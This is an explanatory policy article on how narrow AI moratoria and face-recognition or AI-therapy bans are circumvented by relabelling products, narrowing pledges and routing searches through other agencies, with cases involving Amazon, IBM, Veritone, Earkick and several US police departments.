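# How narrow AI moratoria are circumvented, and how to draft restrictions that hold

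## What is a narrow AI moratorium, and when does it leak?

A moratorium is a halt to an activity, for a set time or indefinitely. Governments impose moratoria by law, and companies adopt them voluntarily. AI moratoria have covered the sale of face-recognition software to police, the export of advanced chips to China, and the training or release of new models. Most of these moratoria are narrow, meaning they stop one product, use, sale or release while the rest of the industry carries on. A moratorium leaks when the restricted activity, or a close substitute for it, continues through a route that the restriction does not cover or that nobody polices.

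A ban is a moratorium with no planned end, while a pause is meant to end, perhaps on a set date or when a condition is met, such as the passing of a new law. People use the words loosely, and one can turn into the other. In 2020, Amazon pledged to pause police use of Rekognition, its face-matching service, for one year, and it later removed the end date. The proposed US "moratorium" on state AI laws is different because it would halt lawmaking rather than any use of AI. A bipartisan House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would override such laws for three years.

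A company's pledge and a law differ in who can undo them and who can enforce them. The company can withdraw its pledge with a new blog post, and an outsider who catches it selling anyway usually has little to sue over. If a developer also writes the restriction into its usage policy, the published terms on what customers may not do with its models, it can enforce the restriction against customers, but the public still can't enforce it against the developer. A law binds everyone within its scope, carries penalties and changes only through a public procedure. That scope may be narrow, though. A city council can usually bind the city's own departments but not a federal agency working in the same city.

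### What a restriction can take hold of

A restriction on AI can apply to training, release or use. An AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a name. Training sets those numbers by processing enormous quantities of data. Use is when the finished model handles a request. A rule can forbid training above a certain size and leave the use of existing models alone, or the reverse. At release, a developer can keep the weights and sell access to the model, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it has no practical way to take them back.

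Training and use both consume computing power, or compute, which is the arithmetic that specialised chips perform. A company can buy these chips or rent them from a cloud service, a firm that lets customers run their work over a network on machines in its data centres. A company that rents chips never takes possession of them.

Governments can also control chips as they cross a border by requiring an export licence, which is official permission to send particular goods to a particular foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules. Some rules depend on what the item is and where it is going, and others on who will receive it. The best known of the second kind is the Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence.

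### The six dimensions of scope

Scope is what a restriction covers. It has six dimensions: product, actor (seller as well as buyer), use, supply channel, place and period. Suppose a software company makes the firm-sounding announcement, "We will not sell face matching to police departments for criminal investigations." Face matching means comparing a photograph with a database of faces to identify the person pictured.

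| Dimension | Words in the pledge | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "face matching" | Software that follows a person through video by clothing or gait; a general image model that the customer adapts to compare faces |
| Actor | "we"; "police departments" | A sister company as seller; a sheriff's office, a prosecutor or a private security firm as buyer |
| Use | "for criminal investigations" | Searches for missing people; identity checks at a protest |
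| Channel | "sell" | A free trial; a licence to another firm that builds the matching into its own product |
| Place | none | The company can later explain that it meant only its home market |
| Period | "will not" | Contracts already signed; a change of mind next year |

The pledge covers a transaction only if it meets all five conditions: this company makes it, it is a sale, the product is face matching, the buyer is a police department, and the purpose is a criminal investigation. Anyone who can change one of these can avoid the pledge, so each qualifying phrase narrows the pledge and adds a way around it.

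Of the phrases that limit a pledge's scope, the one about use is the weakest, because it depends on the customer's purpose, which can change. For example, an officer may run a photograph with the honest aim of finding a missing person. If the search turns up a man with an outstanding warrant, it can lead to his arrest instead. A pledge that names no place has a different weakness. Read strictly, it applies everywhere, but usually only the company that wrote it has the authority to interpret it.

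A single deal can also combine several of these routes. For example, a reseller, meaning a firm that supplies another company's product under its own contract with the customer, could offer "video search" to a regional intelligence centre where police officers work. The deal would fall outside the moratorium's wording on the seller, the product and the buyer, so fixing only one of the three would not cover it.

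### Exemption, avoidance, evasion and substitution

Police in Riverton, an imaginary town, could still end up with face matching in four quite different ways. Critics who say that a pledge "failed" tend not to distinguish between them.

Using a deliberate exemption as intended is not a leak, because the author of the rule chose to permit it. If the company adds "except to find missing children" and Riverton's officers look for a missing child, the moratorium has not leaked. Tax Research UK's *the distinction between tax evasion and tax avoidance is essential* (2020) makes the same point about tax reliefs, which are not avoidance when used as the government prescribes, even if the result is socially useless. The moratorium would leak if Riverton opened a missing-child file on every teenage suspect to use the exemption.

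Avoidance means arranging an activity so that it falls outside the words of a rule without breaking the rule. For example, a county's emergency-management office could hold a search subscription and run searches whenever the police ask. The British tax authority, quoted by Tax Research UK, calls this "operating within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". The authority judges the spirit by what Parliament intended. A corporate pledge has no parliamentary record, and often only a press release, so its spirit is much easier to dispute.

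Evasion is breaking the rule and hiding it, as when Riverton's police register as a parks department. *Tax Avoidance*, a British tax text, defines evasion as wilful and conscious non-compliance, and includes sophisticated planning if it rests on deceptive statements to the authorities.

Last, Riverton may buy from a competitor, without anyone breaking or stretching the pledge. Whether this substitution is a leak depends on the pledge's purpose. The pledge worked if the company only wanted to stay out of police face matching, but it failed if the purpose was to stop the police from matching faces. A law that binds every seller prevents this, at least within its jurisdiction.

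The remedies differ. Someone who dislikes an exemption has to argue for a different policy. Avoidance requires redrafting the rule, and evasion requires inspectors and penalties. The only remedy for substitution is to bring more suppliers under the rule.

Avoidance and evasion are easier to distinguish in theory than in practice. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, a study of tax enforcement, McBarnet (2001) argues that nobody can know whether a clever scheme is legal until a court has ruled on it. Many schemes survive because no one contests them, and even when a scheme loses in court, its users usually escape the sanctions and stigma of fraud. Company pledges seldom reach court, so whether a workaround breaches one may never be settled.

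### Why narrow rules invite avoidance

Avoidance is much older than AI, and the fullest accounts of it come from tax and finance. McBarnet, who interviewed lawyers, accountants and regulators and worked with Christopher Whelan on company accounting, calls it creative compliance, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating the policy behind it. It takes money or know-how, and a view of the law as raw material for a client's lawyers to work on. They look for gaps and for exemptions that a client can be made to fit. Rigid definitions and thresholds suit them best, because they can see exactly how to keep a client just outside a precise rule.

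Her clearest case is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. A company with a risky venture to hide could therefore split the venture's shares into two equal classes, keep one and place the other with its bank. Each side appointed half the directors, so the venture met neither test. But the parent's directors had two votes for every one that the bank's directors had, so the parent controlled the venture while keeping the debts out of its own accounts.

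Tighter wording may only lead people to find another loophole. British financial firms once paid bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance, a payroll levy. When the government extended the levy to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine.

In *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Texas Law Review, 2010), law professor Victor Fleischer defines regulatory arbitrage as structuring a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and the way regulators treat it. Such gaps are unavoidable because lawmakers must define their categories in advance, and no definition matches the economics of every deal. The parties can also redesign a deal long after lawmakers have written the rules.

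Fleischer describes three kinds of legal inconsistency that people can exploit. First, two bodies of law may treat the same transaction differently. When the private equity firm Blackstone sold units to the public in 2007, it presented itself as passive for tax purposes and as an active business under investment-company law. Second, one body of law may treat two nearly identical transactions differently. Foreign holders of American shares owed a 30% withholding tax on dividends, so some signed contracts with investment banks that paid them the same amounts free of the tax. Third, the legal treatment may change on a known date, and people can act before or after it, whichever suits them.

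The restructured deal is clumsier, and the parties go ahead only while the regulatory saving exceeds the extra cost. Fleischer adds legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, and expects large, well-advised firms to overcome them most easily, to the point where whole areas of regulation become optional for such firms. Still, plenty of people leave gaps in rules unexploited. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman asks why there is not more arbitrage if it pays so well.

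The economist Charles Goodhart (2008) argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that effective regulation penalises the firms inside it relative to those just outside, so business moves outwards. In an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report on the financial crisis that he co-wrote, he added that regulated firms also open connected operations outside the boundary, as banks did before 2007 with investment vehicles that they kept off their balance sheets. When the boundary is a size limit, activity clusters just below it. A supervisor who finds nobody trying to get around a rule should suspect that the rule has no effect.

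A restriction can serve its purpose even when the activity moves elsewhere. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the large London office project, British bank regulators were relieved, because their job was to keep British banks out of trouble and foreign banks had taken on the risk. Whether Riverton's purchase from a competitor is a failure also depends on the restriction's purpose.

Tax and banking are extreme cases, with very large sums at stake and a whole profession of advisers. A police department that wants a face matched has fewer lawyers and may worry more about bad press from a workaround. The parallel with AI is therefore stronger for chipmakers and cloud companies, which have the money and lawyers, than for a small public agency.

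### Why drafters write narrow rules anyway

Some of the narrowness comes from politics. Lobbying and compromise shape the text, as McBarnet notes, and legislators cannot foresee every case. Some of it comes from a wish for certainty. In *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility*, Freedman says people often take certainty to require specific rules rather than a general principle against avoidance, though she favours the principle. Clear lines also help enforcers. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* worries about boundaries but still prefers "bright line" rules to supervisors' discretion, arguing that supervisors find discretion hard to use when everyone is euphoric. In export control the reason is more practical, since an official can check a chip's specifications but not a buyer's intentions.

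Broad restrictions have drawbacks too. If the invented company changed "face matching" to "image analysis", it would also cut Riverton off from software that blurs bystanders' faces in body-camera footage. The same appendix rejects regulating every financial firm alike as incompatible with a market economy, and regulating none as politically unacceptable. The line therefore has to fall somewhere in between, and someone will always be just outside it. Fleischer thinks the right amount of regulatory arbitrage is above zero, because some of the rules people avoid are bad.

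Companies have a simpler motive for narrow pledges, which is to protect revenue. A company criticized for its police contracts can drop the few that prompted the criticism and keep the rest.

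## How does a banned product become a permitted one?

Redefining the product is the easiest way around a narrow restriction, because the supplier, the customer and often the contract can stay the same. A restriction has to define its target, whether as a feature (face comparison), a purpose (criminal investigation) or a category (therapy). But customers usually care about getting a result, such as finding one man in forty hours of video, and a product outside the definition can often deliver much of it.

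A supplier can build a new product without the forbidden feature, much as chip designers build to just under a numerical limit. It can also keep the product unchanged and describe it differently, which is relabelling in the strict sense. A company that wrote the restriction itself may need to do neither, because it can say the restriction was always narrower than people thought.

A gap in a rule's wording shows only that someone could relabel a banned product to avoid the rule. Good evidence that someone had done so would be a change in the product's name or claimed purpose, made because of the rule, while the underlying software stayed the same.

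### Amazon's moratorium and the FBI

Amazon's cloud service Rekognition can match faces, detect faces without matching them, recognise celebrities, and label objects such as cars and guns in images and video. On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon published a two-paragraph post titled *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The headline covered the whole product, but the text announced a halt to "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". Amazon exempted organisations that help to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children, including Thorn and Marinus Analytics. Marinus works with law enforcement, so some police work could still benefit from this deliberate exemption.

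Readers took Amazon's post for a general ban. *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* (Vanian, 2020) reported that the company would pause sales of Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) worried mainly about the time limit, and asked for a "blanket moratorium on law enforcement use" until the dangers were addressed. Amazon hoped Congress would write rules within the year. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely without giving a reason.

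In January 2024 a reporter noticed a new entry in the Justice Department's public inventory of its AI systems. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* describes the entry, "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr", as an FBI project in its "initiation" phase. Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation, but it described the moratorium much more narrowly than the 2020 post had.

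| June 2020 post | January 2024 statement | What the narrower words leave out |
|---|---|---|
| "facial recognition technology" | "face comparison feature" | Face detection and analysis, and every function that does not involve faces |
| "police" | "police departments" | Possibly federal agencies and prosecutors; Amazon has not said |
| "use", without limit | "in connection with criminal investigations" | Searches for missing people; perhaps crowd monitoring or identity checks |

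Judging by the dates, Amazon does not appear to have narrowed its pledge to make room for the FBI. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced archived copies of the service's terms and found the "criminal investigations" limit in captures from 26 June 2020 onwards, sixteen days after the announcement. A capture from 24 June did not mention the moratorium. Amazon used the narrow wording again in its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, and a spokeswoman repeated it in 2023 to the journalist Mark Wilding.

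Amazon made a broad promise to the public and, within about two weeks, wrote a narrower one into its terms. Its claim that it never relaxed the moratorium is fair if the terms are the moratorium. But most people had read only the post or news reports of it, and they would reasonably disagree. Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future told FedScoop that a company in this position can decide for itself what its promise means.

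The May 2026 terms of AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) still bar police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, and still permit it for finding missing people. But just above that clause, the terms set conditions for "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. These agencies must have a trained person review the evidence before acting on a match, publish a description of how they use the technology, and, except in an emergency, obtain an independent review, such as a court order, before sustained surveillance of one person. AWS defines such an agency as a government body whose main business is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution.

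Amazon most likely wrote conditions for a use it forbids because it counts some agencies, perhaps including the FBI, as law enforcement but not as police departments. The conditions could also be meant for kidnapping cases, in which the search for a missing person is part of a criminal investigation, or for use after the moratorium ends. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covers federal agencies and whether state or local police could use the face functions through the FBI, but Amazon answered neither question.

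It is also unknown whether the FBI has used Rekognition to match faces under Project Tyr. The inventory entry does not mention facial recognition. It describes customising the tool to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information", and it is unclear how much the last phrase covers. The FBI could search for weapons without analysing faces, because Rekognition's functions need separate permissions and access to object labels does not automatically include face analysis. But the Justice Department would not tell FedScoop whether the FBI had any such limits, and the FBI declined to comment to Computer Weekly.

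One piece of earlier history points the other way. Nextgov, a government technology news site, reported in 2019 that the FBI had begun piloting Rekognition's face matching on surveillance footage the year before. The Justice Department did not say what became of the pilot or whether Project Tyr grew out of it, and a related record in the FBI's online library is heavily redacted. Later inventories have not settled the matter. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* counted 50 FBI entries for 2025, up from 19 the year before. Nine of the 50 were high-impact systems, and their entries often did not name the vendor.

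If the FBI used only the object functions, it complied with the text of both the 2020 post and the later wording, though hardly with the headline. If it compared faces in a criminal case, compliance depends on whether Amazon counts the FBI as a "police department".

In a separate dispute, Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee who is suing the company in Britain, alleges that it sold Rekognition's face matching to UK police. AWS denies breaching its moratorium, and Biometric Update had not verified the documents from the case when it published *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. The 2020 post named no country, so a proven sale to British police would be much harder for Amazon to explain than Project Tyr.

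### Following people without their faces

Veritone, a video-analytics company, built a new product instead of reinterpreting an old promise. Its tool, Track, searches recorded video for people by body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. An investigator picks the attributes, and the software finds people who match and arranges the sightings into a timeline across cameras and places. The footage can come from body cameras, drones, YouTube or the doorbell cameras of residents who agree to a police request.

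According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), Veritone's Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors had been using it in criminal investigations since August 2024. Veritone offers it through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Microsoft, which both restrict American police use of their own face-recognition services.

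Critics usually have to infer the motive for avoiding a restriction, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, stated his. He said the "whole vision" behind Track began with the question of how to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". He also gave a reason unrelated to the law, that Track works when a face is hidden or out of view. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* adds that Veritone advertises Track as working without personally identifiable information and complying with privacy law.

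The design works because face recognition laws often refer to "biometric data". Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, says the phrase generally means fixed characteristics such as faces, fingerprints and gait, not things a person can change, such as a coat. Body size is hard to place in either category. The software also uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users cannot search by it.

Wessler objects that the legal difference hardly matters in practice. Someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has a profile nearly as stable as a face, and following it through many saved videos is, in his words, "pretty equivalent to face recognition". He also thinks Track goes further in one respect, because police can now search footage that has no face clear enough to match, which they would have had no reason to look at before. His colleague Jay Stanley calls the technology "potentially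 authoritarian" and fears that federal agencies could misuse it to watch protesters and immigrants. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, replied that Track is a "culling tool" for reaching the important parts of a video faster, not a general surveillance tool.

Gacek's description fits an investigator with one incident and many recordings to review. It fits less well with a tool that assembles a person's movements across locations, and Steelberg said Veritone was less than a year from running Track on live video. Track replaces face recognition for following people, but a search for a red backpack cannot by itself identify a stranger, as a comparison with a mugshot database can, so police still need another way to learn who someone is.

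The evidence that police use Track to get round bans is weaker than the headlines suggest. Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025) reported that at least a dozen states limit police face recognition, and that some authorities had turned to Track as a result. But the MIT Technology Review report it drew on could not establish whether anyone was using Track where a ban applies. San Francisco and Oakland have near-complete bans, and Veritone has public-sector clients in California, but this is only suggestive. Steelberg mentioned several court cases with evidence from Track but would not name them. Veritone clearly designed Track for the gap in these laws, but there is still no proof that any police force bought it for that reason. A force that did would be avoiding its local law without breaking it.

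### IBM and the words "general purpose"

IBM appeared to go further than Amazon. Two days before Amazon's post, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company was leaving the business. His promise, quoted in ERP Today's *IBM changes face with $70m UK Gov recognition software deal*, was that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He also opposed using any vendor's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

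Three years later IBM won a contract to build a biometric matching platform for the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration and policing. The award notice (Home Office, 2023) dates the contract 28 June 2023 and sets out five stages. The early work is on fingerprints. Stage three adds a face-matching algorithm for immigration records and prepares for police use, and stage five is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The contract runs for five years, with an option on three more. The notice valued it at £65.7 million. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* reports that this figure was later corrected to £54.7 million.

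In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, Wilding compares the contract with IBM's earlier statements. The platform uses one-to-many matching, which compares a photograph with many stored images. In September 2020, IBM had described one-to-many systems as the type of face recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", racial profiling or other abuses. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International argued that no use of one-to-many matching is compatible with human rights law and that IBM should stop selling it.

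IBM denied any conflict. Its spokesman said the company still did not offer general purpose facial recognition. He said the platform helps police and immigration officers identify suspects against a database and cannot take in video, which is typically needed to pick faces out of a crowd. The lack of video does distinguish the platform from live surveillance, but it does not protect a person whose passport photograph ends up in a police search, which is the use Mahmoudi had in mind.

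Whether the letter's statement covers the platform depends partly on the meaning of "general purpose", which the spokesman repeated without defining. If it means a ready-made product for any buyer, a system built for one ministry falls outside it, and so would almost any large government contract. If it means face matching that can serve many ends, a platform that handles passports, immigration and criminal suspects looks fairly general. The statement was also limited to IBM's own software, so a platform running another firm's algorithm would fall outside it under either definition. The award notice does not identify the maker of the face algorithm.

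IBM kept to a defensible reading of a sentence that most people had taken to mean it was leaving the field. Nobody has shown that it relabeled a product it had withdrawn. Its promise on human rights is harder to read narrowly, but the company and its critics disagree about what counts as a violation.

### "Real-time" and "post" identification in the EU AI Act

Legislators can define their terms in advance, as the European Union's AI Act tries to do for remote biometric identification. This means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act prohibits police from doing this in "real time" in publicly accessible spaces, with some exceptions. "Post" identification runs the same comparison on material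 that cameras have already captured. The Act does not ban police from doing that but attaches extra procedural rules, according to EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*.

A police force could try to avoid the real-time rules by making its camera matching system wait two minutes before each comparison and calling the result "post". The European Commission's *Recital 17*, a paragraph of the Act's explanatory preamble, rules out escaping those rules "by providing for minor delays" and reserves "post" for comparisons made after a significant delay. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the test depends on the facts of each case and that one device may be able to work in both ways, so a camera's label doesn't determine which rules apply.

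Recital 17 doesn't specify the delay in minutes. A number would have been easier for police to follow, but they would also have known exactly how long to wait, which is McBarnet's complaint about precise thresholds. Without one, a force searching hour-old footage cannot be sure which rules apply.

Identifying people after a long wait raises a different problem because it is lawful. In a briefing on the draft Act, covered in Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*, the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the distinction between live and later identification "arbitrary". It argued that police could stockpile faces from indiscriminate scanning and identify people later. For someone worried that the state will learn which demonstration they attended, a search the next morning is about as bad as one on the spot. But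 police who wait can no longer stop the person in the street, so a legislator worried mainly about instant interception might think the distinction sensible.

The briefing describes how police could relabel a system, but so far this is not a documented case of relabelling. Retrospective searching is also older than the Act. *Pre-market requirements, prior authorisation and lex specialis* (European Law Blog, 2021) notes that French criminal procedure already provided for it, and describes a burglar in Lyon whom police identified with such a system. In 2019 the burglar failed to have its use and reliability questioned in court. The Commission's original proposal put the same strong requirements on live and retrospective systems before they could go on the market. A police force that moved a live system to overnight searches after the ban took effect in early 2025 would be better evidence of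 avoidance.

### Therapy and "self care" in Illinois

On 1 August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by chatbot. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* prohibits anyone from acting to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, but it exempts public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". Whether a service counts as therapy therefore depends on its purpose, while the exemption depends partly on what the supplier claims. Other states have followed, and Ruder (2026) counts seven with bans in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*.

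Earkick, which makes a mental health app with a cartoon panda chatbot, has by its own account relabelled its product. In early 2024 it avoided the word "therapy", as Gulf Today's *AI chatbots are here to help with your mental health* (2024) reported. Wording already mattered, because apps that made no explicit claim to diagnose or treat a condition fell outside the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration. Then users began calling the panda a therapist in their reviews, and the company adopted the term so that the app would appear in searches.

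*People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reports that in September 2025, weeks after the Illinois law took effect, Earkick's website changed its description of the product from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Shastri reported no change to the software, and Earkick remained available in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called parts of the law "very muddy" and maintained that the app does not diagnose anyone.

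Earkick was not alone. *New Laws, Same Mission* (Stephan and Bay, 2025), a white paper from the company, reports that some firms were removing words like "therapist" from their websites to avoid regulatory risk, while others were switching off features in certain states. Earkick's own relabelling was incomplete, since a disclaimer at the foot of the paper still calls the product "Earkick AI Therapist".

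It is uncertain whether the new name is enough to make the product legal. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*, reads the Illinois law as exempting apps sold purely as self-help. That is the natural reading, but the exemption covers "materials" and "resources". A program that answers a distressed person looks more like a service, and the Act treats a service meant to improve someone's mental health as therapy, whatever its maker calls it. The regulator could pursue Earkick on that argument. The Act's list of forbidden conduct, which includes detecting emotions, would not help the regulator much, because it restricts how licensed professionals use AI and does not apply to a company with no therapist on its staff.

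Illinois's licensing department said the state's AI therapy law would protect patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker signs state leg prohibiting AI therapy in IL*). A chatbot is no better qualified after its company stops calling it a therapist, so dropping the claim does what the state asked only if the state just wanted to stop software from posing as a therapist.

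General chatbots such as ChatGPT did not need a new label, because their makers do not market them as therapy, although many people use them for it. In *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, published by IGPA, a University of Illinois policy institute, Gerke, a law professor, calls this a gap in the Act and notes that some apps have pulled out of the state. One of them, Ash, which was marketed as AI therapy, blocked users in Illinois and showed them a message complaining that the law banned apps like Ash but still allowed unregulated chatbots.

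## How do agencies get results from tools they may not use?

A restriction on a tool usually bars an agency from buying or operating it. But a detective trying to identify a robber needs only the result of a face-recognition search, which can be a name in an email. If the rule does not clearly forbid the agency to request, receive or act on that result, the detective can send a photograph of the robber to someone who is still free to run the search. Agencies can do this without a new product such as Veritone's Track.

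City bans on police face recognition are especially easy to get around in this way because police forces share information with their neighbours every day. A trade group counted 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, that had voted for such bans (MacMillan 2024, Washington Post). Most of these places have neighbours with no ban. When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, councillor Ricky Burgess told colleagues that the city was already using the technology through the state of Pennsylvania, "and we have no control over it whatsoever". He called the bill window dressing.

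These searches are hard to spot afterwards. Investigators treat a match as a lead, build the case on other evidence and rarely mention the software in their reports. Prosecutors in most places don't have to tell the defendant about it.

### Asking the neighbours

In June 2020, Austin's city council passed a resolution that bars city employees from using face recognition or "information obtained" from it. The only exception is for "imminent threat or danger", and it requires the city manager's approval.

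Austin police got results anyway through police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, who had a licence for Clearview AI. The software compares a photograph with billions of images scraped from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, according to the emails that MacMillan obtained, Austin officers explicitly asked Leander for a face search at least six times, and Leander sent results without a clear request in at least seven other cases. Some of the searches appear to have produced matches. "That's him! Thank you very much," one Austin officer replied to a set of pictures, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and a detective who wrote to him in December 2022 had heard of him from Austin's robbery unit.

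This breached the resolution, which covers results as well as software. A spokeswoman for the Austin police said that neither the department nor the city had ever authorised the searches, which rules out the emergency exception. The department promised to review the cases. Clearview's terms forbid police customers to share access outside their agency, and in 2023 the company said it would restrict the export of results, but the Leander officer appears to have kept pasting pictures into emails.

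In San Francisco, MacMillan counted at least five searches since the city's ban took effect in 2019, none of which returned a match. SFPD's *Addendum to the Inaugural San Francisco Police Department Annual Surveillance Report* (2023) lists four requests by two officers. One of the four covers two crimes, which probably explains the Post's count of five. Three requests went to a fusion centre, an office where state and local agencies pool intelligence, and one went to the police in neighbouring Daly City.

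Judging by the dates in the addendum, ignorance of the ban is a fair excuse for the first officer but a poor one for the second. The first officer made two requests in May 2020, after the ban took effect on 15 July 2019 but before the department held its first training on it in September 2020. In January 2021 a bulletin told all members that it was unlawful to obtain face-recognition information "from city or non-city entities" outside very narrow exceptions. Nearly five months later, the second officer sent stills and video of a stabbing suspect to the fusion centre, and six days after that to Daly City. Neither search helped, and an officer recognised the suspect after the department had circulated three alerts.

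A police spokesman told the Post that San Francisco's requests, too, violated the local ordinance and that nobody had authorised them. He declined to say whether the officers faced discipline, and the city imposed no consequences on the department. The officers do not seem to have hidden the requests very carefully, but the department did not disclose them to the city's legislators until February 2023.

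San Francisco police may have made more of these requests. In July 2024 Secure Justice, a non-profit whose director helped draft the ordinance, sued the city. IBIA's *Speed Read*, a biometrics trade newsletter, quotes a San Francisco Standard report on the suit's records, which show at least six more officers making at least seven more requests, some in emails titled "Facial Recognition". If the records are accurate, the total is about a dozen requests. Government Technology's *Lawsuit Says S.F. Police Violating Facial Recognition Ban* reports that the suit also asked for an audit of five years of prosecutions that used surveillance technology. In mid-2026 the director, Brian Hofer, told 48 Hills for *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* that the group was still litigating over the ban.

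### A match nobody requested

An officer can get the same result without asking for it. Police departments routinely send neighbouring forces "be on the lookout" fliers with a suspect's picture, and any force that receives one can run the picture through its own software and send back a name. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney until 2022, told the Post he had seen evidence that the city's police commonly did this, which he said gave them plausible deniability. The police spokesman called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

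One case surfaced in 2020, when the San Francisco Chronicle reported that police had charged a man with illegally firing a gun after the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the area's fusion centre, matched his face. EFF, a digital rights group, later recounted that police had circulated a bulletin with a camera image of the suspect. The centre's staff ran the search and forwarded the result. The department said it had not asked for the search and had identified the man by other means. Mike Sena, who runs the centre, said his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a hit and would not "just sit on it" if the hit was a murder suspect.

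Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, a department that inadvertently receives face-recognition information does not break the city's ban if it did not "request or solicit" the information and logs it in its annual report. The exception seems sensible, since nobody can stop a neighbour from sending an email. But a detective who sends a flier to a fusion centre that always replies with its matches has good reason to expect one. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to soliciting. If it does not, and the department logs the result, the practice is avoidance. If the department uses the result without logging it, the exception no longer applies.

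### New York: a fire marshal with a Clearview account

New York City had no ban on face recognition, but the police department's own policy allowed detectives to compare a suspect's picture only with the department's repository of photographs. This ruled out Clearview, whose images come from the open internet. The Fire Department, which investigates arson and whose marshals have police powers, had a Clearview contract.

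Police were looking for a young man accused of throwing what they said was a rock at a pro-Israel protester near Columbia University in April 2024. On 3 June, a fire marshal emailed a police detective that he had run a photo "through our facial" and that it matched a 2022 graduate of a suburban high school, according to a letter from the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represented the man. The marshal also obtained his state motor vehicle records. internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* adds that a digitally altered version of a photo was used in the lineup from which a witness identified him.

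On 17 June 2025 Judge Valentina Morales of the Manhattan criminal court dismissed the remaining charge, aggravated harassment in the second degree. She recognised that the police had relied on the Fire Department to do "what the NYPD could not", as quoted by the Legal Aid Society. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* reports that she found the emails showed the Fire Department using its own police powers in the investigation.

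The judge dismissed the case because prosecutors had not disclosed records in time and so were not ready for trial within the statutory limit. She did not rule that police may never use another agency's match. The other agency's search counted against the prosecutors mainly because they had failed to pursue the records of that search.

The police policy did not cover the Fire Department, so the marshal's search did not break it, and the detectives seem to have given him the photograph to avoid it. The court, however, treated the search as unauthorised. It also found the access to the motor vehicle records unlawful, so that part broke the law however one reads the policy.

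The Legal Aid Society has since asked the city's Department of Investigation to look into the police, as Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025) reported. It has also sued the Fire Department for its Clearview contract and policies. Legal Aid's complaint describes a similar route inside the police department. In one case, the unit that normally runs face searches reported "no match", and a few hours later a detective uploaded a possible match from a different police unit with its own software.

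### New Orleans: matches from a private camera network

In New Orleans, police got face matches from a private non-profit, Project NOLA. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the group had been scanning faces on more than 200 cameras across the city. When a camera spotted someone on a list of wanted people, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The Post linked the network to dozens of arrests since early 2023, at least four of them for non-violent offences.

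The city's 2022 ordinance let police use face recognition only to look for a specific suspect in a violent crime, not as a general "surveillance tool". They had to send each image to trained examiners at a state centre and report the searches to the city council. None of the Project NOLA arrests appeared in those reports. The department responded that it did not own, manage or condone the system.

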